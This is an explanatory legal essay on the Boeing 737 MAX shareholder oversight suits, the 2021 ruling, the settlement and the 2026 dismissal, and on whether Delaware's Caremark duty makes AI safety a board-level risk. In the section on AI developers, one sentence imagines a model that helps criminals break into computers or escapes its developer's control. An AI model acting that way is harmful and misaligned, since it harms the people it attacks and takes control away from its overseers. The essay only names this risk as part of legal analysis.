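# The Boeing 737 MAX shareholder case as a precedent for board oversight of AI safety

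## The duty of oversight and the 2021 ruling

The Boeing 737 MAX shareholder case is a lawsuit that two public pension funds led against Boeing's directors and officers after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. The funds, one from New York and one from Colorado, owned Boeing shares. They argued that the directors had never set up a way to oversee airplane safety, and that Boeing lost billions of dollars as a result. In 2021, the judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, allowed the central claim against the directors to go ahead (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The parties settled two months later, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed a second suit over airplane safety at Boeing.

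The case came before the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in disputes over corporate management. Most large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so the court's rulings on directors' duties matter far beyond the state and the aircraft industry. Lawyers and scholars now cite the 2021 ruling when they argue that boards must oversee the safety of artificial intelligence. How well the ruling supports that argument depends on exactly what the judge decided.

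### Suing on the company's behalf

When bad management harms a company, the company is the legal victim, and its board normally decides whether to sue. This creates a conflict of interest if the people who did the harm sit on the board. A derivative suit addresses this by letting shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Any money they win goes to the company.

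Because such a suit takes a decision away from the directors, Delaware judges require shareholders first to ask the board to sue or to show, with specific facts, that asking would be pointless. Lawyers call the second option showing demand futility. In an oversight case, the judge asks whether each director faces a "substantial likelihood" of personal liability or depends on somebody who does. If that is true of a majority, the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue. The Boeing funds argued that it was true of nine of the twelve directors in office when the suit began.

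The judge has to weigh the merits at the pleading stage, before any witness has testified under oath. She assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true, but not its vague accusations, and draws reasonable inferences from those facts in the shareholders' favor.

Books-and-records demands matter because outsiders rarely know what happened in a boardroom. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute gives shareholders a qualified right to inspect certain company documents if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating a credible suspicion of wrongdoing. *Max Oversight Duties* (2022), Roy Shapira's law-review article on the Boeing case, reports that Delaware judges had long urged shareholders to use this right before filing an oversight suit. It adds that in the years before the Boeing ruling, judges had also begun granting access in more cases and to more kinds of documents,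 including emails.

### Caremark, Stone and Marchand

The Boeing funds relied on a duty named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision. In it, Chancellor William Allen reasoned that directors must try to ensure that information about wrongdoing inside the company can reach them. He also called breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, a phrase Delaware judges have repeated since.

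In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's doctrine and defined when directors are liable under it. As Zurn explains, shareholders can plead an oversight failure in two ways. In a reporting-system claim, they allege that the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". In a red-flag claim, they allege that the directors had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, typically by ignoring a clear warning of misconduct.

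Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors consciously disregarded their duties. Even gross negligence is not enough. The law firm Goodwin (2019) told its clients that the directors must have known that they were not doing their jobs, or have ignored red flags.

The bar is this high for two reasons. First, Delaware law lets companies shield directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for bad faith, and a looser oversight duty would expose directors to liability for carelessness despite that shield. Second, judges might assess a board's conduct with hindsight. They ordinarily defer to a board's informed, disinterested decisions under the business judgment rule, but that rule protects decisions, and an oversight claim is about something the board failed to do. As Shapira explains, the requirement of actual knowledge protected directors instead,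 by keeping judges from deciding after a disaster what directors ought to have found out before it.

The requirement also explains why these claims usually fail. A disaster, even one that involves lawbreaking, does not prove that the board knew its controls were bad. Shareholders must connect the harm to what particular directors knew, working from outside the company. Until recently, sparse board records tended to help the defense, because it was hard to show that directors had knowingly ignored a problem the records never mentioned. Almost any compliance effort was enough to answer the claim, and some scholars dismissed the duty as a "toothless tiger".

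The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) improved shareholders' odds in oversight suits. The defendants were the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products carried listeria, a bacterium that killed three people. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the outbreak forced Blue Bell to recall all its products, stop production at all its plants and lay off more than a third of its workforce. The Court of Chancery had dismissed the shareholders' suit, but the Supreme Court revived it because the complaint alleged that the board had made no real effort to monitor food safety, the most obvious risk for an ice-cream company.

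The court called that risk "essential and mission critical", a phrase that has stayed in use. A mission-critical risk is one so central to the business that judges expect the board itself to monitor it. Directors may choose how to monitor it, but they have to try. At Blue Bell, no board committee dealt with food safety, no rule required management to report on it, and the board had no schedule for discussing it. Managers received worrying reports but passed only favorable ones on to the board. The court was willing to infer bad faith from gaps like these.

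Jones Day told clients in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) that the facts were unusual and that oversight claims remained extremely hard to win. Blue Bell was also a small company with a single line of products, whereas Boeing had about 140,000 employees.

### Two crashes and one sensor

The account that follows comes from the shareholders' complaint and the company documents behind it. Zurn had to take its specific allegations as true.

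In August 2011 Boeing's board approved an updated 737 with larger, more efficient engines to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The new engines sat differently on the wings and tended to pitch the plane's nose up. Boeing's engineers corrected for this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down.

MCAS relied on one external sensor, which measured the plane's angle against the oncoming air. Birds, lightning or freezing temperatures could make such sensors misread, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, received more than 216 reports of failures between 2004 and 2019. In 2013 engineers proposed a feature to catch false readings. Managers turned it down because of its cost and the extra pilot training it would require. Boeing's own safety analysis found that MCAS could cause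 a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would respond within four. The manuals for American airlines contained no specific information about MCAS.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 157 more. In both crashes, MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the American grounding lasted twenty months. In 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation.

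The injury at issue in Delaware was those costs, not the deaths. Zurn acknowledged that this might seem callous. She wrote that the dead and their families were the primary victims, but that corporate law also recognizes harm to the company and its shareholders, whose claim was the only one before her.

### The reporting-system claim

Zurn held that airplane safety was as critical to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, and that outside regulators set binding rules in both industries. She then compared the gaps in the two boards' oversight one by one. She followed the gaps listed in *Marchand* because the allegations were so similar, but cautioned that they were not a checklist.

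The judge first considered the board's committees. From 2011 until August 2019 Boeing's board had five, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The Audit Committee was responsible for risk, but in practice it dealt mostly with financial risk, meaning whether Boeing had the cash and the suppliers to build the MAX fast enough. It never assessed the safety of the MAX during development. Boeing's lawyers pointed to occasions when the committee had discussed safety, such as its response to FAA questions about battery problems on the 787 Dreamliner. The judge held that these scattered instances did not show that the committee had been assigned to oversee safety. The complaint noted that several American airlines had board-level safety committees.

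The full board did not regularly discuss airplane safety either. Three people who attended the August 2011 meeting recalled no director asking what larger engines would mean for safety. Boeing answered that its directors had toured factories, seen safety described as an "enduring value" in slides, and followed the FAA's certification of the plane. Zurn concluded that they had followed certification to track production schedules and revenue. Drawing on *Marchand*, she added that a company can satisfy its regulator even if its board has no monitoring system of its own.

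Management had no standing obligation to report on safety either. Directors heard about it when executives chose to raise it, and what they heard was reassuring. At the hearing, the judge asked Boeing's lawyer where she could find the board's instructions to management on what to report. He could not point to a written protocol and argued that the practice itself was the protocol. She was not persuaded, because a board that lets management decide what to report about a mission-critical risk cannot know what it has not been told.

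The board was missing a good deal of safety information. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the MAX factory near Seattle wrote to the head of the 737 program that he was now "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". The company's main internal channel for safety concerns, the Safety Review Board, had no link to the directors, and no board committee reviewed whistleblower complaints about product safety. Boeing's lawyer conceded that nothing in the record suggested anyone had briefed the board on MCAS before the first crash. After that crash the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the existing fleet would average one fatal accident from MCAS every two to three years. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own assessment, but management kept telling the board that the plane was safe.

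These gaps in oversight might still show only negligence. Bad faith required knowledge, which Zurn inferred from the gaps themselves, as the Supreme Court had done in *Marchand*. She added that she hardly needed the inference, because the directors' own words showed what they knew. On March 15, 2019, the director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a full board meeting to quality. He reminded David Calhoun, then the lead director, that when both had served on the board of Medtronic, a medical-device company, every board meeting had opened with product safety. Later that year Calhoun told newspapers that Boeing's board had met "very, very quickly" after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. According to the complaint, neither statement was true, and the judge reasoned that Calhoun at least must have known what the board should have been doing.

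This part of the ruling has the weakest support. Collins wrote his email five days after the second crash, and he said in it that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. Calhoun gave his interviews even later. The Medtronic passage is stronger evidence, since it shows that two directors had seen this kind of oversight at work and could recognize its absence. But the claim needed a majority of the board, and for the other directors it rests mainly on the inference from the gaps.

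### Between the crashes

A red-flag claim ordinarily depends on a working reporting system, because the warning has to reach the board. Zurn had just concluded that Boeing had no such system, but she declined to decide whether the missing-system and red-flag claims were logically compatible. Instead, she accepted Boeing's assertion that it had extensive systems and asked how the directors had responded to news of a crash that no one could have missed.

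The directors requested no information in the week after the Lion Air crash. On November 5 Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, sent them a half-page email that said the company believed the fleet was safe but did not mention MCAS, the plane's new flight-control system. Two days later the FAA issued an emergency directive about an unsafe condition in the plane, and on November 12 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from airlines and pilots. Collins, a director, forwarded a summary of the article to Muilenburg, who told the board that the allegation was "categorically false".

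The directors first met on November 23, the day after Thanksgiving, on a call that Muilenburg had described as optional. Nobody kept minutes. Management's talking points for the call survive and include an explanation of MCAS and a planned software update, so the directors who dialed in may have learned more than they had from the emails. The funds' lawyer replied that the document looked like a draft and that nobody had shown that Muilenburg read it out.

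The agenda for the regular meetings on December 16 and 17 allotted five minutes to a four-page legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. Boeing blacked out the whole memo before giving it to the shareholders. Another five minutes went to eight "watch items", including the factory disruption that was delaying MAX deliveries. The judge attributes this schedule to the full board in her account of the facts but refers to the Audit Committee in her analysis. On February 25, 2019, thirteen days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the board recorded a decision to "delay any investigation" until the regulators had finished or the board thought an internal investigation appropriate.

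Waiting for the official investigators is not obviously bad faith, and under Delaware law directors are not liable for an honest attempt at oversight that fails. Zurn ruled against the directors on this point because they had public reports contradicting their chief executive on a matter of life and death, and there was no sign that any of them had checked his answer. They had treated the crash as a publicity and litigation problem.

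### What the judge did not decide

Zurn dismissed two claims. The first was against Boeing's officers. The funds never explained in their briefs why the directors could not be trusted to decide whether to sue management, so she dismissed the claim without addressing whether officers owe the same duty of oversight. The second concerned Muilenburg's departure in December 2019. The board had let him retire with unvested stock awards worth about $38.6 million, and the funds alleged that it was buying his silence. Zurn found no specific facts to support that theory. She reasoned that letting a chief executive leave quietly could serve a legitimate purpose by sparing the company further damage.

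The judge let some claims proceed, ruling only that the facts alleged in the complaint, if true, would expose a majority of the directors to a substantial likelihood of liability. The case settled before discovery began, so no court tested those facts at trial or found the directors liable.

### 44,100 documents

Shapira thinks the most important part of the ruling is its first footnote. In it, Zurn records that the funds had used Section 220 to obtain more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages, before suing. Boeing had a strong incentive to include anything that made its board look good. If the documents contained no evidence that directors had discussed airplane safety, Zurn could reasonably infer that none existed, so a gap in the records that would once have protected directors now counted against them.

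Shapira sees the case as a shift in corporate law. Earlier oversight suits had mostly concerned rules that protect investors, such as those on financial reporting, but here a judge examined how a board handled public safety. A company's size also no longer excused its directors, as it had in 1963, when the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hold the directors of Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer with some 30,000 employees, liable for misconduct deep inside the company. Shapira also argues that judges had begun asking what directors should have known and whether they had done enough, rather than only what they knew and whether they had done anything at all. Stephen Bainbridge, another corporate-law scholar, complained that the ruling left every manufacturer exposed.

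Shapira's reading is supported by Zurn's sentence that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response to the first crash fell short. "Should have been aware" is the language of negligence, whereas *Stone* requires actual knowledge. But Shapira reads too much into another passage. He says that the judge faulted the board for spending only five minutes on safety, but by her account the board spent those minutes on a legal memo and delivery problems. Her account is worse for Boeing's directors than his, but it also makes the ruling less demanding of other boards, because she was describing directors who did not discuss airplane safety and set no minimum for those who do.

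Even without a trial, the ruling changed the advice law firms gave directors. Shapira documents that in the following weeks, firms told boards to assign each critical risk to a named committee, require regular reports from management and connect whistleblower channels to the board. He welcomes this because directors who profit from risky decisions have good reason not to learn about them.

He also worries that the old protection against hindsight has weakened, because anyone who searches 44,000 internal documents after a fatal accident will find something that looks damning. He fears that directors will turn needlessly hostile toward management in a crisis, now that the judge has held one director's encouraging note to Muilenburg against the board. He finds it hard to accept that the officers escaped the suit. By the judge's own account, executives falsely reassured the board about the MAX,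 yet her ruling left the directors to decide whether Boeing should sue those executives. To bring that case, the directors would have had to argue that they had failed in their own duty.

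## The settlement, the safety committee and the 2026 dismissal

Insurers paid the whole $237.5 million settlement of the 737 MAX case, so the directors paid nothing. Mediation had begun on September 3, 2021, four days before Zurn let the central claim proceed. The parties agreed in principle on October 6 and filed the signed agreement on November 5. Boeing received the money, minus the fees of the lawyers for the two pension funds that had sued. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* put the possible fees at nearly $30 million, but the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022) awarded $18.26 million, including expenses. That left Boeing $219.24 million, about 1 percent of what it said the MAX grounding had cost.

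The settlement was still the largest recovery in an oversight case that the court had ever approved. At the approval hearing, the funds' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, explained the reasoning behind it (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). The directors' and officers' insurance came to $550 million, far more than the most likely defendants could pay themselves. He said that insisting on personal contributions would have ruled out a deal funded by insurance. The board could also have handed the case to a special litigation committee, a group of directors with the power to investigate the claims and then settle them or seek their dismissal. That would have paused the suit while legal costs used up some of the insurance.

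Friedlander also thought it would be "very difficult" to prove that the board's failure to set up a safety-reporting system had led to the flawed plane. The claim about the months between the crashes was stronger, but the damages would have been far smaller, because Boeing would have had to ground and fix the MAX anyway. Friedlander was defending a settlement, so he had reason to dwell on the weaknesses of his case. But his doubts concern the part of the 2021 ruling that applies most widely, since any company's board might lack a reporting system and few boards ever face a warning like the Lion Air crash.

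Two of the more than 96,000 shareholders who received notices by mail objected to the settlement, and both wanted the directors held to account. Walter Ryan, who owned about $6 million of Boeing stock, wanted at least a token payment from individuals such as Muilenburg, who, according to his lawyer, had left with $62 million. Zurn called the wish for contrition understandable. She reasoned that a trial might have led to a finding of liability but could not have changed how Boeing's board worked.

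### What Boeing agreed to change

The settlement committed Boeing to these changes:

- Boeing would add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three such directors on the board.
- Its bylaws would require different people to serve as chair and chief executive.
- Only independent directors would sit on the Aerospace Safety Committee, the board committee responsible for the safety of Boeing's aerospace products. Senior safety and engineering executives would report to it at least twice a year, including on significant dealings with the FAA and on concerns that employees had raised. The chief aerospace safety officer would also report to the full board twice a year.
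- For five years, an ombudsperson would hear confidential concerns from Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Ombuds Blog (2021) quotes the terms: the ombudsperson meets the committee at least once a year and can go to it directly if management is not dealing with a problem.
- Boeing would keep considering safety measures when it set executives' pay, and would publish an account of its safety improvements since the crashes.

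Except for the ombudsperson program, the commitments bound Boeing for at least four years. Counted from early 2022, that minimum period ended in early 2026.

Several of these changes made existing practice binding. The board had already taken the chairmanship away from Muilenburg in October 2019 (Catchpole, 2019, *Boeing's Board of Directors Strips CEO Muilenburg of His Chairmanship*). Boeing's governance principles already separated the jobs of chairman and CEO, and two directors already had the relevant expertise. The ombudsperson program was new, but the main gain from the other changes was that Boeing could not quietly drop them once public attention had moved on.

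### Who created the safety committee

Boeing's board approved the Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash and more than two years before the settlement that many accounts credit with creating it. Boeing (2019) announced the committee that September and named a retired admiral, Edmund Giambastiani, as its chairman. When the Department of Justice agreed in January 2021 to defer a criminal prosecution of Boeing over the FAA's evaluation of the MAX, it listed the committee among the steps the company had already taken.

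Even Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, lists the committee among the settlement's reforms. At the 2022 hearing she had described the reform more precisely, as an amendment to the committee's charter. The New York and Colorado funds sued in June 2020, after the board had formed the committee, so their suit cannot be credited with its creation. The suit did secure rules on who could sit on the committee and what management had to tell it.

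Sources also differ on the approval date. AP's *Judge OKs Boeing Settlement with Investors Over 737 Max* (2022) puts it in February 2022, while Zurn dated it to March in a later ruling. Zurn approved the settlement from the bench on February 23 and entered final judgment on March 22, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a case page from the funds' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser.

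### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug flew off the left side of the cabin of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9 MAX that had just reached 15,000 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening designed for an optional exit. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely back in Portland.

Four bolts should have held the door plug in place. The fuselage came from Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70 percent of each 737 MAX, and arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with defective rivets. Boeing workers had to remove the bolts and open the plug to replace the rivets, and nobody put the bolts back. None of the workers on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. They made no record of the removal and closed the plug without a quality inspection.

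The FAA grounded 171 similar jets, effectively capped MAX production at 38 a month, and audited manufacturing at Boeing and Spirit. By March 2024 it had alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, including quality-control failures at both companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, later described the errors behind the blowout as symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues". The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement.

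Boeing's directors reacted much faster than their predecessors had in 2018, when the board first met 25 days after the Lion Air crash. The Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more the following week, and planned for some members to join an inspection of the Renton factory.

### Why the second suit failed

Three public pension funds, two from Ohio and one from Oklahoma, sued 25 current and former directors and officers. They first filed in a federal court in Virginia, which dismissed their oversight claims in December 2024 and directed them to Delaware. The Delaware case went to Zurn. She ruled on August 13, 2026, by which time she had joined the Delaware Supreme Court and was sitting in her former court by special designation.

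The funds did not allege that Boeing's board had no system for overseeing safety, and would have struggled to. Airplane safety came up at every board meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers sent it regular reports on manufacturing risks, recent incidents and repairs to earlier defects. The Audit Committee monitored compliance with FAA rules and with the Justice Department agreement.

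Instead the funds brought a red-flag claim. They had used Section 220 to obtain board papers, and their complaint devoted 95 pages to reports that the directors had allegedly ignored. Zurn objected to the number of reports, because a board would put itself at risk by asking for more information if nearly every report of a problem could support a claim of disloyalty. She repeated a line from the defendants' brief, "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." The full records now protected Boeing's directors, whereas gaps in the records had counted against them in the first case.

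### What counts as a red flag

Zurn's reasons for rejecting the alleged warnings imply four conditions for a red flag. It must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, rather than running the ordinary risks of its business. The directors must have seen it. The need for action must be so plain that ignoring the warning implies a conscious disregard of duty. The misconduct it points to must resemble whatever later caused the harm. Even if a warning meets all four conditions, shareholders must still show that the directors ignored it in bad faith, which a slow or ineffective response does not prove.

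Many of the reports concerned what Zurn considered business risk. The directors knew that Boeing had a "[n]ew and inexperienced workforce" after the pandemic, that suppliers were sending defective parts, and that delays meant some work took place out of sequence. Inexperience played a part in the blowout, but the directors had heard about it as a general difficulty in hiring and training, along with what managers were doing about it.

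Other reports had no clear link to the blowout. They covered debris left inside aircraft, poor control of tools, unapproved parts and alleged retaliation against employees who did certification work for the FAA. The Ohio and Oklahoma funds argued that such problems make planes less safe in general. Zurn wanted facts connecting the problems to the missing bolts or to the breach of the Justice Department agreement.

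Record-keeping was the closest match, because FAA rules require a record when workers remove a part, and the Renton workers made none when they took out the bolts. In 2022 and 2023, managers told the board in annual compliance reports that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The complaint did not show that the directors knew what those notices were about, so Zurn held that they had not been warned about record-keeping.

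This part of the ruling is in tension with her earlier criticism of a board that let management decide what to report. The directors of 2022 and 2023 knew that the regulator had taken formal action against Boeing, and they could have asked why. The two rulings are legally consistent, because the second group of funds did not challenge the reporting system and a red-flag claim depends on what directors actually knew. But the alleged warning closest to the cause of the blowout failed as a red flag because the board had heard so little about it.

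The funds came closest to showing a known, lasting breach of the rules with their evidence on stamping, in which workers certify that they have completed a task. Some workers were stamping incorrectly. Managers reported in 2023 that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts to fix it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". They also described those efforts, which included new training, simpler instructions and a root-cause analysis, in which they attributed much of the problem to employee confusion. Zurn concluded that the directors had been following a problem that management was working on, and that nothing in the reports called for the board to step in.

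Zurn dismissed the remaining claims more quickly. The funds alleged that the directors had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They modeled this claim on a case against Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine-safety laws to save money. She found nothing comparable at Boeing, where managers had postponed targets when problems arose. In December 2022, for example, they moved the target date for building 38 MAX jets per month from the end of that year to mid-2023. Because the oversight claim against the directors had been dismissed, the board could decide for itself whether to sue the officers or recover anyone's pay, so those claims failed too.

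### Narrower law or the same law?

Law firms disagree about how much the 2026 ruling changed. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues at Fried Frank, argues that Delaware judges had been letting more oversight suits past the pleading stage and that Zurn took a stricter line. It contrasts her approach with a 2025 decision that let a suit against the directors of Regions Bank go forward. It also acknowledges that Boeing's facts were unusually good for the defense. The board had spent years overhauling safety, nothing suggested a deliberate choice to break the law, and the injuries were minor.

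Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) presents the ruling as a clear restatement of established law, timely because other states have been telling companies that Delaware is too hard on directors. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, also stresses continuity with earlier law, but their firm represented Boeing and the defendants.

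Skadden's reading is more persuasive on the rules themselves, because Zurn took her conditions from earlier decisions, including the requirement that the warning resemble the harm. Fried Frank's is more persuasive on how she applied those conditions. She treated two years of steady noncompliance, which had been reported to directors as noncompliance, as a problem being managed rather than a warning. But Yim and colleagues get an important detail wrong when they say the removal records concerned data taken out of public registries. The records concerned parts taken out of airplanes.

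No report of an appeal seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though one may have been filed. Related cases continue in the federal courts. In September, investors asked an appeals court to reconsider its refusal to let them sue as a class over Boeing's statements about safety, according to *Investors Ask 4th Circuit To Reconsider Boeing Class Certification Decision* (Mealey's, 2026). That request does not affect the Delaware dismissal.

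### The two rulings compared

| | 2021 ruling | 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Door plug blowout, eight minor injuries |
| Main claims | No reporting system; ignored the first crash | Ignored dozens of reported problems; set unsafe production targets |
| Board committee for safety | None until August 2019 | Aerospace Safety Committee, at least 23 meetings in 31 months |
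| Safety at full board meetings | Not a regular topic | Discussed at every meeting |
| Reports from management | When executives chose to raise safety | Regular reports to the board and two committees |
| Most serious warning | A fatal crash, then press reports contradicting the chief executive | Steady noncompliance in certifying work, with plans to correct it |
| Result | Main claim against directors went ahead, then settled | All claims dismissed |

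The same judge reached opposite results, but both times she asked whether the directors had made a good-faith effort. The Lion Air crash would easily meet her 2026 conditions, since every director knew about it and the second crash had the same cause. Nothing in the later board papers came close to meeting those conditions.

Because the test is about effort, the 2026 ruling is little evidence of whether the Aerospace Safety Committee made Boeing's planes safer. The committee's meetings helped protect the directors from liability even though the Renton factory had sent out a plane with bolts missing. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks and keep a record of their work as they go. A board could follow that advice mainly to protect itself in court.

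One blowout does not prove that the reforms were useless, either. The settlement had been final for less than two years at the time, and Boeing had lost many experienced workers in the pandemic. Nobody has counted the defects that closer board attention may have prevented. The stamping reports are better evidence than the blowout because they cover one problem over several years, and it did not shrink while directors were watching it. But they cannot show how many workers would have stamped unfinished work if no committee had been asking about it.

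## Is AI safety a risk that the board itself must monitor?

By June 2026 no Delaware court had issued a final decision on an oversight claim about AI. Lawyers who advise boards therefore argue from older cases, and nearly all of them cite the 2021 Boeing ruling. Their argument runs like this:

1. Directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor any risk that is critical to their company's business.
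2. For some companies, the safety of AI is such a risk.
3. A board with no system for monitoring AI safety is therefore open to the kind of claim that Boeing's directors faced.

The general duty has been settled law in Delaware since *Marchand*. The open question is whether AI safety falls under it.

### What commentators take from Boeing

Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), three lawyers at the firm Akerman, make the boldest prediction. In *Operational AI Washing*, they expect Delaware courts to apply *Marchand* and the Boeing ruling to AI "without modification", and they warn boards not to wait for a precedent. In *Director Oversight of AI Requires Strong Processes and Good-Faith Engagement* (March 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster more modestly advises boards that occasional updates from management may not be enough when a risk is mission-critical.

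Law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI does not change the legal standard, but does change how directors prove their good faith. He made this argument in two March 2026 posts, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* on Columbia's CLS Blue Sky Blog and *Algorithmic Oversight* at Oxford. Both posts summarize the same paper, so they count as one opinion.

In a June 2026 guest post on The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, New York investment bank lawyer Patrick Meson calls the decision to deploy AI "a Caremark event" that can expose directors to personal liability before anyone switches the tool on. In an article on the legal website JD Supra, Michael Volkov cites the gaps in Boeing's oversight in arguing for a board-supervised AI compliance program.

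Some of this commentary overstates the 2021 ruling. Volkov writes that the court used the doctrine "to hold Corporate Boards accountable", but the court only let a claim proceed, and the case settled before anyone had proved it. Meson presents the shareholders' allegations as facts, while MoFo correctly describes the case as a set of allegations. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, says the ruling created "an enhanced duty of supervision" for companies with unusual risks, but the judge, Zurn, applied the existing duty. In 2026 Zurn quoted an earlier decision that even for mission-critical operations the doctrine "does not demand omniscience".

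### The advice to boards

The commentators largely apply to AI the advice law firms gave boards after the 2021 ruling, which was to put a named committee in charge and require regular reports from management. They also want the committee's charter to state this responsibility and the minutes to show what directors asked.

Coleman and colleagues explain that a duty written into a charter survives a change of committee members and is visible to shareholders who inspect the company's records. They add that minutes offer no protection if they record only an update from the chief technology officer, with no action taken. Better minutes would show, for example, that directors asked about a backlog in testing the company's underwriting model and requested written answers within 30 days.

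MoFo would start with a list of every use of AI in the company, ranked by risk, so that the board can concentrate on the riskiest. Volkov wants the board to put AI on the agenda of every quarterly meeting and to include a director with technical expertise. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) suggests making AI experience a criterion for at least one member of the audit, risk or governance committee.

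These steps address the gaps the judge found at Boeing in 2021, and the dismissal of the second Boeing suit suggests they work as legal protection, but they are not legal requirements. The full board can monitor AI itself, even though Coleman and colleagues write that a board without a committee in charge of AI has, for legal purposes, "no one watching". *Marchand* gave directors "great discretion" to design a system that suits their company.

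### Companies that build AI and companies that use it

Most of this advice is for companies that use AI in some other business. Business Law Today notes that companies selling generative AI have different obligations from those that only use it, but does not explain the difference.

An AI developer is the closer parallel to Boeing because the danger comes from the product it sells. A model that helps criminals break into computers, or that escapes its developer's control, is roughly equivalent to an unsafe Boeing airplane.

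For a company that only uses AI, the critical risk is usually one that existed before the technology. A bank has to check for money laundering whether it uses clerks or software. Meson gives this example, along with lending, hiring and insurance, and stresses that buying software does not transfer legal responsibility to the seller. He reports that in July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student-loan company whose AI underwriting had produced worse results for some racial groups and some immigrants. A company that builds its own application on a developer's model takes on more responsibility, because it chooses the data, the safeguards and the amount of human review.

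A bank resembles Boeing less than an AI developer does, but its legal position may be closer to Boeing's because banking regulators, like aviation regulators, have long enforced detailed rules. AI developers do much of their work without such rules.

Matera points out that when a company uses AI to monitor itself, the software that decides which complaints and transactions people review also affects which warnings reach the board. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never raised. But they might be liable if they learned that the software was missing problems and did nothing. One sign of missed problems might be that alerts were falling while regulators' inquiries were rising. This argument does not depend on AI safety being a mission-critical risk, because the AI is part of the reporting system.

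### Business risk and positive law

The main obstacle to the argument is that Delaware judges distinguish between obeying positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations, and managing business risk, meaning the chance of loss that comes with a lawful business plan. Judges generally leave business risk to directors.

In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders sued the bank's directors over losses tied to subprime mortgages. The Court of Chancery dismissed their oversight claim, reasoning that a judge looking back can almost never tell whether directors weighed a business risk correctly. In *Clovis* (2019), the company was testing a cancer drug under binding rules for clinical trials, and the court let an oversight claim proceed. It distinguished a board's oversight of compliance with such rules from its oversight of risks "inherent in its business plan". Directors have discretion over how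 much risk to take, but that discretion doesn't extend to breaking the law. Zurn relied on both decisions in 2026 and also quoted a third, from 2023: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white."

The SolarWinds case does the most to weaken the argument that boards must monitor AI safety. In 2020 hackers used the software updates that SolarWinds sent its customers to get into thousands of organizations, including federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022 (*Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*), and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, points out that the court accepted cybersecurity as mission-critical for companies that provide services online. But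 the judge reasoned that, without a statute or regulation on the point, how much to spend on stopping outside criminals is a question of business risk.

If criminals misused an AI developer's model, the developer would be in much the same position as SolarWinds. The SolarWinds case also shows a gap in the commentators' argument, because a claim against directors may fail even if the risk is mission-critical. In both *Marchand* and the 2021 Boeing case, binding safety rules already covered the company's product. Coleman and colleagues recommend cybersecurity oversight as a model for AI, which is sensible management advice, but the SolarWinds directors won a case about their oversight of cybersecurity.

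The judge in the SolarWinds case could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable over business risk alone. He had in mind extreme bad faith by directors, regardless of how dangerous the technology was. Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics misses this when it suggests that AI might qualify because the potential harm is so large.

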